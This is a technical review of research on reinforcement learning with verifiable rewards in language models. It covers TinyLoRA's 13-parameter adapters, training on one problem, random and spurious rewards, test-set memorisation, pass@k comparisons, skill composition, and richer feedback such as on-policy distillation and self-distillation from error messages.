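Two thousand attempts give about eight pass counts, which together carry at most about 64 bits. The comparison somewhat favours Bayesian optimisation, because the test took the model's most probable answer at each step and only Bayesian optimisation could train for that directly. The gains were also small, at around 2 points for Bayesian optimisation and 1 for GRPO. Bayesian optimisation lost its advantage as the number of trained parameters grew, and it did worse than GRPO at 64 and 256 parameters.

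### What the 208 bits leave out

The 208 bits describe a change to a particular model, whose 7.6 billion weights take up about 122 billion bits at the same precision. The 13 numbers would accomplish nothing useful in an untrained network of the same shape.

The changes that the 13 numbers can make also depend on the directions in which they move the weights. These directions add little to the length of the description, since anyone with the frozen model can recompute U, Σ and V, and a short program can regenerate the random matrices from a seed. The random matrices contain no mathematics, so it is surprising that adjusting 13 numbers makes the model better at mathematics.

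Training only 13 parameters can only work if good settings of the weights are very common near the starting model. A random line through a room will nearly always hit a wall but almost never a thread hanging in the middle. Similarly, a random 13-dimensional slice through 7.6 billion dimensions will usually miss the good models unless the set of good models extends in nearly all of those dimensions. TinyLoRA's slice isn't completely random, because it works through each matrix's strongest channels, where a small adjustment has a large effect.

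The count also omits the choice of training settings. For each adapter size, Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates, which control how far each update moves the numbers, with three random seeds for each, and reported the best rate. Recording the chosen rate takes less than 3 bits, but finding it took 21 runs, or about 1.9 million verdicts if every run used all 90,000. They also chose the number of channels and the sharing arrangement after further runs on smaller models.

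The 208-bit figure may be too high, since the numbers may not need 16 bits each. Morris and colleagues found that 32-bit numbers worked better, even after allowing for the extra storage, possibly because training moves the numbers in tiny steps that coarser storage would round away. But that precision could be unnecessary after training. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rounded trained TinyLoRA numbers to five possible values, or 2.3 bits each, with only a small loss of accuracy. If the 13 numbers could be rounded the same way with similarly little loss, they would fit into about 30 bits.

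### Why supervised fine-tuning needed more room

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method separates useful information from the rest. A worked solution contains both the steps that make it correct and the writer's habits, such as word choice and layout. Nothing in the example marks which parts matter, so supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce all of it, and a tiny adapter uses most of its capacity on irrelevant details. When a phrase appears equally often in right and wrong attempts, training with rewards raises and lowers its probability by equal amounts, and the effects cancel. Habits that lead to correct answers become more likely because training raises their probability more often than it lowers it.

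The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed the source of the training text along with the training method. Reinforcement learning used text the model had written itself, while supervised fine-tuning used solutions from elsewhere. Imitating another writer could take a larger change even if every token in the examples were useful. The paper acknowledges that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

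Zhu and colleagues first trained a large adapter by reinforcement learning, then used the resulting model as a teacher for a student restricted to TinyLoRA, a tiny adapter. The student generated its own attempts, and the teacher provided a training signal on every token. On mathematics problems, this gave about 10 per cent higher rewards than training the tiny adapter directly on verdicts for the same number of steps. So a tiny adapter doesn't need sparse feedback, and the source of the text may matter more than how much feedback comes with it. The result also implies that a change can be stored in fewer parameters than are useful for finding it.

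### Other families of models

The most impressive results come from Qwen models, whose pretraining may have included problems like those in the tests. The newsletter article *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters* called the experiments "interesting but incomplete" and described them as another case of reinforcement learning making Qwen better at mathematics.

Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, but reached 85 per cent on GSM8K with 500.

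Kulkarni and colleagues tested ten models from four families in 2,098 training runs. Their version of TinyLoRA shared the same trainable parameters across the whole network, which is more restrictive than giving each group of matrices its own. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction training, training four parameters added 6.9 points on MATH-500 with GRPO and 10.3 with Bayesian optimisation. Training 256 parameters with GRPO added 16.9 points, and a LoRA adapter with 81 million parameters added 28.5. Four parameters therefore produced about 24% of the LoRA adapter's gain with GRPO and 36% with Bayesian optimisation.

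Base models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families gained at most 1.9 points from training four or fewer numbers. For the Qwen2.5 instruction models, the gains were too small to distinguish from noise. The original headline result also came from a Qwen2.5 instruction model, so these runs do not confirm it. They don't refute it either, because they used a different adapter, answer length and set of training problems.

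The Llama results differ but are consistent with each other. Training a handful of parameters did almost nothing, training 500 helped a good deal, and training the 3 million in a rank-1 LoRA adapter matched full training. This evidence suggests that the change requires more parameters in Llama than in Qwen, but still far fewer than the whole model has. At 16 bits each, 500 parameters take up 8,000 bits, which is less than a tenth of the number of verdicts in the GSM8K run.

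Researchers disagree about whether rank 1 is always enough. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 12 kinds of adapter and found that rank-1 adapters severely limited what models could learn about reasoning. It also found that training could become unstable or collapse when an adapter started from a matrix's strongest channels, which TinyLoRA uses successfully. Learning rate could explain part of the disagreement about rank 1. Thinking Machines searched for the best rate at each rank, and in its supervised tests the best rate for rank 1 was lower than for higher ranks. A comparison at a single rate could therefore make rank 1 look worse than it is.

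A larger adapter can perform worse than a smaller one. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that performance under GRPO was about the same across low ranks but collapsed abruptly at high ones. The collapse recurred with different random seeds, and neither larger batches nor more attempts per problem prevented it. Researchers who tested only high ranks might conclude that the task needs full training, even though a smaller adapter would work.

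### Programming, databases and a robot arm

Zhu and colleagues extended the measurement beyond mathematics to programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Their small adapters kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy. The penalties they report imply that describing the change took fewer than about 10,000 bits for mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

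They wanted small descriptions because these limit how much a model can overfit its training problems. At most 2ᶜ different changes have descriptions of C bits. For any one of them, the chance of scoring much better on m randomly chosen problems than on new ones falls exponentially as m grows. If m is large enough, it is unlikely that even one of the 2ᶜ changes has a misleading score. Leaving out some smaller terms, the accuracy on new problems is at most

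√(C ln 2 / 2m)

below the accuracy on the training problems. With 8,000 bits and 450,000 problems, the gap is at most about 8 points. For the 208-bit change and the 7,500 problems of GSM8K, the limit is about 10 points.

The accuracy that Zhu and colleagues guaranteed on new problems of the same kind as the training problems was 9 to 51 per cent higher than the untrained model's, so the improvement could not have come only from memorisation. The guarantees do not cover how the change affects the model's other abilities.

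Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, tested those side effects in a simulated robot arm controlled by a 7-billion-parameter network that used camera images and written instructions. They trained between 8 and 384 TinyLoRA parameters to make the arm carry objects higher. The reward was a graded score for height, with a penalty for failing the task, so each attempt could provide more than one bit of information.

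GRPO trained 256 parameters over 12,800 attempts and raised the arm by 85 mm on one training task and 44 mm on the other, while the robot still succeeded 93 per cent of the time. An evolutionary method with the same number of parameters raised it by 120 and 135 mm, but used about 61,000 attempts. Adding the word "high" to the instruction had almost no effect. The robot also carried a bowl higher in a task it hadn't trained on.

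The average success rate on the eight tasks left out of training fell from 96 per cent to 54 after GRPO and to 24 after the evolutionary method. Tcheng and Zhu could reverse most of this drop by multiplying the trained numbers by a fraction. At 60 per cent of full strength, the GRPO adapter still gave half the extra height, and success on those eight tasks recovered to 93 per cent.

Adapters with more parameters generally raised the arm further for the same drop in success on other tasks. When Tcheng and Zhu scaled each GRPO adapter until success on the other tasks was 75 per cent, the 8-parameter adapter raised the arm by about 3 mm on the training tasks, and the 256-parameter adapter raised it by about 50 mm. An adapter with only a few parameters may have no setting that raises the arm without disturbing the movements that other tasks need.

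## Experiments on whether the ability was already in the starting model

If adjusting 13 numbers makes a model better at mathematics, the model could presumably do most of that mathematics already. Researchers have tested this idea by removing nearly all the information from the feedback, giving the starting model many more attempts, and setting tasks built from skills they had taught the model.

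### Training on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single mathematics problem. Each batch held 128 copies of the problem, and the model attempted every copy eight times, so each training step used 1,024 attempts. A program gave a reward of 1 to attempts that reached the recorded answer and 0 to all others.

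The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. Training on one problem raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, and its average over six mathematics tests from 17.6 to 35.7 per cent. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, raised them to 73.6 and 35.9 per cent.

The researchers examined another problem that worked well, about the pressure of wind on a sail. The last step is taking the cube root of 2,048, which is 12.699. The recorded answer is 12.8, so the program rejected the more accurate 12.7. Before training, the model gave 12.7 in 58 per cent of its attempts and 12.8 in 6 per cent, so learning the recorded answer took about 4 bits. The model may also have learned from the verdicts that the answer has to go in a box. It can't have learned much else from them, although it made more than 1.4 million attempts before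 it began to overfit.

Within 100 steps the model solved its training problem nearly every time, but its accuracy on other problems kept rising. When it was trained on the sail problem, its average accuracy across the six tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. After about 1,400 steps, its answers to the sail problem became long multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, but it still answered the test problems clearly and accurately.

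Nearly every problem Wang and colleagues tried raised accuracy on MATH-500 by about 30 points or more, and a problem from one branch of mathematics also improved results in other branches. The exceptions were problems so hard that the model rarely earned a reward. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single mathematics problem can also improve a model's performance in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one.

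Part of the gain came from learning to give answers in the expected form. Wang and colleagues found that this may account for most of the improvement from training on some single problems, and for a similarly large part of the improvement from training on the full set. When they trained the model with no reward, using only a term that encourages varied outputs, its MATH-500 score rose by 27.4 points, nearly three quarters of the 37.6 points it gained from training on the best-known single problem.

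Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of improved reasoning should at least require the trained model to beat the untrained model given a better prompt. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) made this model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", and its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.2 to 60.4 per cent without any training.

### Random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues also replaced the correct verdicts with worse ones. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the reward rule. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500.

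| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the starting model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Verdicts decided by coin toss carried no information about mathematics, but training on them improved the model nearly three quarters as much as training on correct verdicts. Rewarding 70 per cent, 30 per cent or 0.1 per cent of attempts at random eventually produced similar gains. The model did not improve when no attempts were rewarded.

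The wrong answers are easier to explain. Many were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them was mostly sound. The model also received the reward only when it stated an answer the checker could parse.

Unlike Qwen models, Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse. OLMo, whose developers publish its training data, improved substantially only when the rewards were for correct answers. Shao and colleagues also repeated the one-problem experiment and found that, with few exceptions, it worked on Qwen models and not on others. Wang and colleagues, however, had reported gains with a small Llama model.

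Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to a behaviour that the Qwen mathematics models had learned in pretraining. In 65 per cent of its answers, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python code and predicted its output, because it could not run the code. It got 60.9 per cent of those answers right, compared with 28.0 per cent of the others. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0 for the others, but only 28.0 is consistent with the overall score.) After training on random rewards, the model used code in up to 95.6 per cent of its answers.

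Using code more often probably explains only part of the gain. If the model had used code for every problem, and its code solutions had been right as often as before, it would have scored 60.9 per cent, a gain of 11.5 points rather than the actual 21.4. Shao and colleagues mention that the model also repeated itself less, another useful change.

To test whether code caused the improvement, the researchers rewarded every answer that contained the word "python". The Qwen mathematics models improved, and within 20 training steps the larger one was using code in more than 99 per cent of its answers. Other models improved little. Rewarding boxed answers no longer produced a gain when the answers also had to contain no code. But rewarding wrong answers with the same restriction still produced the full gain on MATH-500 and a smaller gain on harder tests.

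Writing code does not help every model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92 per cent of its answers, but was right 39.9 per cent of the time with code and 61.5 per cent without. Both correct and incorrect rewards led it to write code less often, and switching from code to ordinary prose accounted for 94 per cent of its gain in accuracy. The Llama models hardly ever wrote code before training, so the rewards had no such habit to strengthen or suppress.

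### How a random reward can change behaviour

GRPO subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, so random rewards penalise about as many right answers as they encourage. On average, the two effects should cancel. So even if most of the rewarded attempts happen to be right, this shouldn't be why random rewards work.

They don't cancel completely because GRPO uses clipping, which limits how much the policy can change in response to one batch of attempts. A trainer usually makes several updates from each batch, and at each update GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the attempt. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, GRPO stops raising a rewarded token's probability once it has risen by that much, and stops lowering a penalised token's probability once it has fallen by that much.

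With random rewards, a token whose probability has changed by less than 20 per cent gets as many pushes up as down. Once the probability has changed by more than that, clipping removes the pushes that would move it further from where it started, and the remaining pushes tend to return it there.

For very likely tokens, this correction works in only one direction. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Clipping would block downward pushes if the probability fell below 0.68, but it would block upward pushes only above 1.02, which is impossible. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping corrects it in both directions. Tokens that start above about 0.83 have no reachable upper limit, so they tend to become more likely over many updates, and the model does more of what it was already very likely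 to do.

Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by removing clipping in three ways. In one, they made a single update per batch, so no token's probability could change before the update. Without clipping, random rewards did not reliably improve the model in 650 steps, although some runs improved by luck. The 2025 paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but a later version of *Spurious Rewards* names clipping as the cause.

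Other researchers doubt that clipping is enough to explain the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation*, a 2025 re-analysis, describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how varied the model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites a study that found the clipping bias too small to carry a signal and reported gains in models outside the Qwen family. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

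Random rewards can also reinforce behaviour that the prompt suggests. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts of meaningless tokens. Some runs put an instruction to solve a mathematics problem before the tokens, and others used the tokens alone. After 500 steps, the two kinds of run had affected accuracy very differently, although neither gave the model a real problem to solve. The instruction presumably made the model write something like mathematics, which the updates could reinforce.

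### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen models had seen the test problems before. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6 per cent. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On problems from the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, released after the Qwen models, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 per cent.

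Qwen's pretraining text therefore almost certainly included many of the problems and their solutions. If so, training on random rewards might only have made the model reproduce those solutions more reliably. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, whose problems were also too new to have been in the pretraining text, fit this explanation. Weak and false rewards changed accuracy there by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

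Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic problems, so that no model could have memorised the test. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five-step and ten-step problems. The model almost never got every decimal place right, so they based the reward on how close the answer was instead of whether it was exactly right. With accurate rewards, the trained model did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards brought at most small and unstable gains, and rewarding the worst answers quickly ruined the model.

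Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards help Qwen because of memorisation, not mathematical ability. Their evidence on MATH-500 is strong, but their arithmetic test changed the model's confidence as well as whether it had seen the problems. On the ten-step problems, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5, and clipping has little effect on such tokens. A better test of whether random rewards can strengthen a genuine skill would use problems that the model had never seen but was confident about how to solve.

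Memorisation also can't explain everything that Shao and colleagues observed, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. But when they retold the same problems with a different story, the model stopped using code, which suggests that the skill depended on familiar wording.

The clipping and memorisation explanations are compatible. Clipping would make likely text more likely, and memorisation is one reason the right text was already likely. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the change inside the network and proposes that false rewards switch Qwen from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

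Some of the apparent learning may have been little more than adjustment to the chat format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower on MATH-500 when the problems came in the official chat format, which the models had never been trained to use. Much of the gain from training only brought the mathematics model back to its original score without that format. The same doubts apply to the results from the 13-number adapter.

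### Comparing pass rates over many attempts

If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the starting model should find the same solutions when it has enough attempts. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem with pass rate p, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. To estimate it, they have the model make n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the number that succeed, c. The estimate is

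pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one success.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@100. Suppose a starting model solves each of 100 problems 5 per cent of the time. After training, it solves 60 of them 95 per cent of the time and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 has risen from 5 to 57 per cent, but its pass@100 has fallen from over 99 per cent to 60. The starting model does better than the trained one once each gets 18 or more attempts per problem.

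*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared starting models with versions trained on verdicts. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, and the experiments on programming and questions about images used other models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

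The trained models fell behind because they lost some solutions even as they became more reliable. As training went on, they solved more problems on a single attempt (pass@1) but fewer within 256 attempts (pass@256). This is probably because training strengthens whichever approach succeeds most often, which makes the rarer approaches that some problems need less likely. Yue and colleagues tested six training algorithms and found little difference between them. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions, however, let models solve problems they previously could not.

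A model given many attempts can also be right by luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get 64 per cent of them right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A fairer test would count a success only when the reasoning is also correct. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for some of the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the starting model had produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Luck therefore doesn't seem to explain the starting models' success, though these samples are small. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

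Other researchers accept the measurements but dispute how far they apply. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) objects that the starting model catches up only on tasks where it already has a decent chance of success. If it can solve nearly all the problems in a few hundred attempts, there is little room to detect anything that training adds. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), the 2025 paper *ProRL* argues that much longer training can make a model solve problems that its starting version fails even with a very large number of attempts.

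The result may also depend on how the model was trained before the verdicts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes experiments by Bansal and colleagues on language models taken from partway through pretraining. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly, the models improved whether they were allowed few or many attempts. When the researchers first fine-tuned the models on written examples, reinforcement learning mostly made their outputs less varied.

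No finite number of failed attempts can prove that a starting model lacks an ability, as the twenty-step task in the first section illustrates. A success in 1,024 attempts also doesn't mean that the model could nearly do the task in practice, because few users would make a thousand attempts or know which one was right.

### Tasks that combine known skills

Nobody can search all of a real language model's pretraining data for a particular skill, so Yuan and colleagues taught a model artificial functions that each change a string of characters. They first used next-token training until the model could predict each function's output, without showing it any combinations of functions. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one function to the result of another.

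The model learned to solve combinations of functions it had never seen, including chains longer than those in its training. On a different task, it could also combine skills it had learned only separately. Neither reinforcement learning on the separate functions alone nor next-token training on the same combined problems taught it to combine functions.

Abdulsalam and colleagues designed a task in which they could check every step. They trained a network from scratch to rewrite strings one rule at a time, for example by replacing "ae" with "c". They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce a long string to a single symbol. They rewarded the network if its steps were in the right format and it ended with the correct symbol, whether or not the steps were valid.

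The researchers also limited each attempt to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. The network had to find shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". At the two hardest levels, the starting network solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. Because all of these roughly 33,000 attempts failed, its average pass rate on these problems was probably below 1 in 10,000. After training, the network could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

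Shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by 12,500 the network was using sequential shortcuts more than single rules. Learning didn't depend on solving the hardest problems by chance, because 60 per cent of the training problems were easy enough to solve without shortcuts. The network could receive rewards on those, discover shortcuts along the way, and then use them on harder problems. Shortcuts developed only if pretraining had taught the network to connect single rules into useful sequences.

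Copying successful attempts worked less well than GRPO. It gave faster progress at first but then stalled, because the network also copied any invalid steps those attempts contained. GRPO also learns from failures, so it makes a step less likely if that step appears more often in failed than in successful attempts at the same problem.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, a language model with ordinary pretraining. After GRPO training on simplifying logic circuits, the model could find in 16 attempts valid shortcut solutions that its starting version rarely found in 1,024. It also used a kind of shortcut that its training problems never required.

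*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning helped models solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on and find calculations with new structures. The models first learned to split the work evenly between parts of a calculation, and had more trouble with long chains in which each part depended on another.

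Training on combinations of ordinary mathematics problems can also help. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one became part of the next, and compared models trained on these pairs with models trained on the original problems. On chains of three problems, training on pairs raised accuracy from 40 to 69 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58 to 78 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter model. However, nobody knew which combinations the models' pretraining data contained.

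### When training fails to combine skills

Training a model on separate skills often does not teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate mathematical skills often solved more than 69 per cent of the problems on each skill. They still failed nearly all problems that needed two skills together, and scored close to zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' results from training only on separate functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks, by contrast, also improves the separate skills.

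*Select and Improve* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a model on chains of three to five algebra problems, is harder to reconcile with the work of Yuan and colleagues. The model improved only if it had first seen written examples of two-part chains, even though it could solve the separate parts and was rewarded for combining them.

The difference may come from how often the models succeeded at the start. Yuan and colleagues found that simple combinations were enough to begin learning, whereas the model in *Select and Improve* started reinforcement learning on chains of at least three problems. That model may never have completed a chain, and so never earned a reward.

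Qu tested this directly with three small language models on artificial tasks. Models that could reliably perform every separate step still did not improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest number of worked examples of combined tasks, the models produced some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then improved their performance substantially.

### Amplification, recombination and acquisition

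Qu proposes measuring, before training, how often a model produces complete solutions in a practical number of attempts and how well it performs each necessary step by itself. If both are high, training on verdicts can increase how often the model produces solutions it can already find. Pass@1 should then rise a lot, and pass@k at large k should hardly change. If the model can do the steps but rarely combines them, successful training should raise both pass@1 and pass@k at large k. If it can't do the steps, it will rarely produce a correct solution to reward, and it probably needs examples first.

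The experiments with one training problem and with random rewards support amplification. Four bits of feedback on one problem about a sail can't teach a model to solve hundreds of other mathematics problems, and random rewards carry no information about those problems. Most of what improved must therefore have come from pretraining, whether it was a skill, a memorised solution or a habit of answering in a certain form. Correct rewards may still do more than amplify. Shao and colleagues noticed that random rewards kept the model using code, while correct rewards eventually made it use less code as its reasoning in ordinary language improved.

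Yue and colleagues' results also support amplification, for training runs of ordinary length on tasks the starting model could already solve occasionally. They don't establish a general limit on what training on verdicts can achieve, because Abdulsalam and colleagues found much larger gains where the starting model almost never succeeded.

The results on artificial tasks support recombination, because models trained on verdicts learned to combine familiar steps in ways that their pretraining had not shown them, provided that they sometimes succeeded at easier combinations. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. A mathematical proof can be new even if every step is familiar, and a model that learns to find such proofs has gained something that its separate skills didn't give it.

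None of these experiments shows a language model learning a basic skill it lacked when the only feedback was a judgment of each complete answer. In other settings, selection can produce skills the learner started without, as with the simulated backflip and programs that learn board games by playing against themselves, but those learners could get useful feedback from the start.

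## Experiments that compare a single verdict with richer feedback

If learning from verdicts is slow because each verdict carries so little information, richer feedback should reduce the number of attempts needed. Researchers have tested this by keeping the task fixed and replacing the verdict with the right answer, a score for each step, another model's probability for every token, or a written explanation of what went wrong.

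### One number among N

In *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a small study on a personal blog, a network has to learn to output one particular number between 1 and N. The network is told the number in one version of the training, and only whether each guess was right in another. The right answer contains log₂ N bits, and a verdict on a random guess carries H(1/N) bits. If the amount of information determines how fast the network learns, the ratio of these two quantities should predict how many times longer it needs with verdicts.

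| N | Attempts, given the number | Attempts, given verdicts | Measured ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 | 9.5 | 7 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 | 65 | 82 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 | 300 | 431 |

The prediction is about right, considering that it ignores the updates a network needs to store what it has learned. The study counts each verdict as one bit, which would predict a ratio of only 6.6 for N = 100. Random guessing takes N attempts on average, even with repeated guesses, and all three counts are higher than that. The study nevertheless treats the growth rate, roughly N to the power 0.89, as a sign that the network did slightly better than random search. More likely, the network had some overhead that mattered less as N grew.

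A third version rewarded guesses according to how close they were. Knowing the exact distance leaves at most two candidates, so a good reasoner would need at most three guesses. The network needed about 7,000 guesses for N = 10, and for the larger values it had not succeeded after 10,000. The author thinks training settled on guesses that earned partial credit. Whatever the cause, the feedback contained far more information than the training method could use.

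### A probability for every token

In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes an attempt, and another model (the teacher) calculates the probability it would have given each token. Training makes a token less likely if the student gave it a higher probability than the teacher did. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) gives an example in which the student answered a question about ice cubes in a frying pan by doing the arithmetic, but didn't account for the ice melting. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

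The company trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics for 70 steps, using verdicts as feedback. It then distilled the trained model into a fresh copy of the base model, which reached the same AIME score in under 10 steps. The company estimates that distillation took 50 to 100 times less computation than training with verdicts, partly because it also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches.

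However, it took 70 steps of training on verdicts to produce the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, and that a model can learn the strategy quickly once it has been found. The saving is also much smaller than the increase in feedback. An attempt of several thousand tokens gets several thousand numbers instead of one, so most of those numbers must have been redundant or of little use.

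Distillation yields more improvement for the computation used when a strong teacher already exists. Qwen's developers tried both reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation on an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU hours. In a similar experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, running the teacher accounted for about half the computation, if the teacher is counted as having 32 billion parameters.

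Distillation also worked with a single mathematics problem. After 5,120 attempts at it, the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME. A teacher's probabilities show at every token how it would have continued, so they can convey much more than the roughly 4 bits that verdicts carried in the sail experiment. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the teacher and student still need compatible patterns of thinking, and the teacher needs abilities beyond what the student met in training.

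### Scores for intermediate steps

*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Gernitis, compared three kinds of reward using the same algorithm, GRPO. Each run trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,600 attempts at MATH problems. Accuracy on 100 held-out problems started at 37.5 per cent. Single verdicts raised it to about 52 per cent, and a teacher model's token probabilities raised it to 43 per cent. Step scores raised it to 48 per cent, but it then fell to almost zero.

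Here a separate model estimated whether each line was on a promising path without having the correct answer, whereas the twenty-step task in the first section assumed a judge who knows which steps are right. The algorithm credited every step with the scores of the steps that followed, so the student could get more reward by writing more steps. In all 18 runs with step scores, its solutions grew until they reached the limit of 1,536 tokens without giving an answer. This way of adding up the scores caused the problem, and a different rule might have avoided it.

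The length limit may also have hurt distillation's performance, since the teacher's solutions averaged 3,211 tokens. The teacher needed about 50 hours on an extra GPU.

Gernitis tested whether denser feedback needs a larger adapter to store what the model learns. It didn't, and a rank-1 adapter did about as well as full training with every kind of reward.

### Error messages

A program that fails its tests usually produces an error message, which training on verdicts discards. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes SDPO, a method that uses these messages to make the model its own teacher. If the model's program divides by zero on line 73, for example, SDPO gives the same model the problem again, together with the error message and, if another attempt succeeded, that attempt's program. The model then recalculates the probability of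 each token in its failed attempt, without writing a new one, and training moves the original probabilities towards the recalculated ones.

The test used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B started at 27.9 per cent, and GRPO raised it to 41.2 per cent. SDPO reached that level with a quarter of the attempts and finished at 48.8 per cent. Producing the messages takes no extra work, and recalculating the probabilities is much faster than writing a new attempt.

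Hübotter and colleagues also varied what the teacher received. When it saw only the model's own successful programs, which can be identified from the verdicts alone, accuracy reached 42.6 per cent after 60 steps. Adding the error messages raised this to 48.3 per cent, while the messages alone gave 39.9 per cent, so they were most useful alongside a working solution. In another test, the researchers averaged the token-level adjustments into one number per attempt, the form GRPO uses. This still did better than GRPO, which suggests that the messages help even when training doesn't use them to locate the mistake. Keeping a separate adjustment for each token did better still.

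All these scores are for problems the model had trained on. Training used half of each problem's test cases, and evaluation used all of them. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, after 200 steps.

| Model | SDPO, training problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
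|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO lost its lead over GRPO on the two Qwen models, even on the training problems. It was ahead at 80 steps, about where the original comparison ended, but GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps. The fourfold saving therefore applied to learning to solve particular problems.

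Hübotter and colleagues applied SDPO separately to each of nine problems that the starting model almost never solved. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent for repeated sampling from the unchanged model. It also solved one problem, after 321 attempts, that repeated sampling did not solve in 2,750. Verdicts alone would have given the model nothing to learn from before its first success, but each failed program also produced a message the model could use.

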